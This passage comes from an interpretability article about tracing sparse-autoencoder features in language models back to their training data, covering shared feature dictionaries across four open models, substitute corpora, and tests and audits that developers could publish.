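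### Open releases with post-training data

Olmo 3's release includes its later training data, called Dolci, with separate sets for SFT, preference training and RL. Ai2 says the preference set includes the preferred and rejected responses, which Goodfire used to trace changes to single examples. For Apertus 1.5, EPFL lists all training datasets, including preference data, as openly available and provides checkpoints for each post-training stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from pretraining through RL, along with data mixtures, training code and configurations.

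Olmicro is less useful for this purpose because its five models are base models. With RL, even a complete set of prompts is not enough to identify what strengthened a feature, because the model learns from answers it generates during training. Researchers would also need a record of those answers and their rewards, or code that reproduces them exactly.

### Matching features across models

If models trained on different corpora have the same features, researchers could study a feature in an open model and apply the findings to a closed one. Features from separately trained SAEs are hard to match, so Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four models of about 1 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each latent is meant to represent the same concept in all four. Training rewards each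 model's code for reconstructing the other three models' activations.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. Ognev and colleagues also left one model out, fixed the dictionary, and trained only a new encoder and decoder for that model. Reconstruction was still nearly as good as with the model's own SAE. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 also fitted the dictionary well.

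Labels often carried over between models, though only about 17% of latents had a label that was very clear in at least one model. For these latents, average clarity across all four models was 0.85 out of 1. The evidence that models use latents in the same way was weaker, since scores for each latent's effect on a model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. A researcher could reasonably take a clear label from OLMo 2 as a starting point for Gemma, but would have to test separately whether Gemma uses the feature in the same way.

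The match may also arise partly because all four models processed the same educational web pages, since even untrained models have latents that respond consistently to particular words. Fitting an untrained model to the shared dictionary would show how much of the match depends on learning. If a feature does appear in models trained on different corpora, documents found in only one of those corpora cannot be necessary for it.

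### Using a substitute corpus

SAE research on models with secret training data routinely uses public text. Ognev and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web corpus, and found nearly the same agreement between models on Wikipedia. Shportko and colleagues combined general web text with the examples used for RL. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses public chat prompts and adds a model's fine-tuning data when it is available.

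A substitute corpus is enough to test a description claim, because a correct label should predict the feature's activity on any suitable text. It gives better frequency estimates for common words than for specialised topics, whose rates vary more between corpora. It can't support an origin claim, since the model may never have read the documents in it.

Researchers can measure the likely error from using a substitute corpus by treating an open model as if its data were secret. They could use the Pile to estimate the frequencies of several hundred concepts in Olmo 3's training data, then compare the estimates with counts from Dolma 3. If a relation's estimated average is 3,000 co-occurrences per pair but the true average is 600, the estimate falls on the wrong side of OLMo-7B's threshold of 1,000. The share of such mistakes would indicate how far to trust the Pile as a substitute for the data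 of similar models. It would be less informative about a model with an unusual data mixture, and researchers often lack the documentation to recognise one. For example, Meta's report on the first Llama listed the data sources and their proportions, but Islam and Zaman found no equivalent breakdown for later versions.

### What a developer could test and publish

A developer can run all these tests on its own corpus. Ai2 notes that tracing a capability through a whole training dataset has so far happened mostly inside large labs. Templeton and colleagues kept their data private but still reported how common a concept had to be to have a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. They withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots. A developer could count concepts in the pretraining corpus itself instead of in a stand-in for the SAE's training text.

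Several other results would reveal little about individual documents:

| Test | What the developer could publish |
|---|---|
| Counting | Approximate counts for a list of terms chosen by outsiders |
| Influence estimates | Each text category's share of the total influence on a feature |
| Retraining a smaller model | Probe accuracy after targeted removal and after random removal |
| Checkpoints | The training stage in which a feature first appears, and the number of mentions by then |

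Counts for a few hundred terms would be especially useful if the developer also published the LRE scores for those terms, because outsiders could then check whether a regression fitted on open models works for a much larger one. Exact counts of rare strings could reveal private information, such as whether a particular person's name is in the corpus, so the developer should publish only broad ranges and leave out the rarest terms.

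Readers would still have to trust the developer's counts and choice of examples. Outsiders could limit selective reporting by fixing the concepts, definitions and measurements in advance. The developer could run the same code on Olmo 3 and publish those results, so that anyone could reproduce that half of the study. An independent auditor with access to the private corpus could check a random sample of the other results.

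The auditor could also plant a known cause, as Goodfire did with goblins. Before the developer trains a small model, the auditor would add documents about an invented subject to its training data without telling the team that traces features. If that team finds a feature for the subject and traces it to the right documents, its results for real concepts would be more credible.
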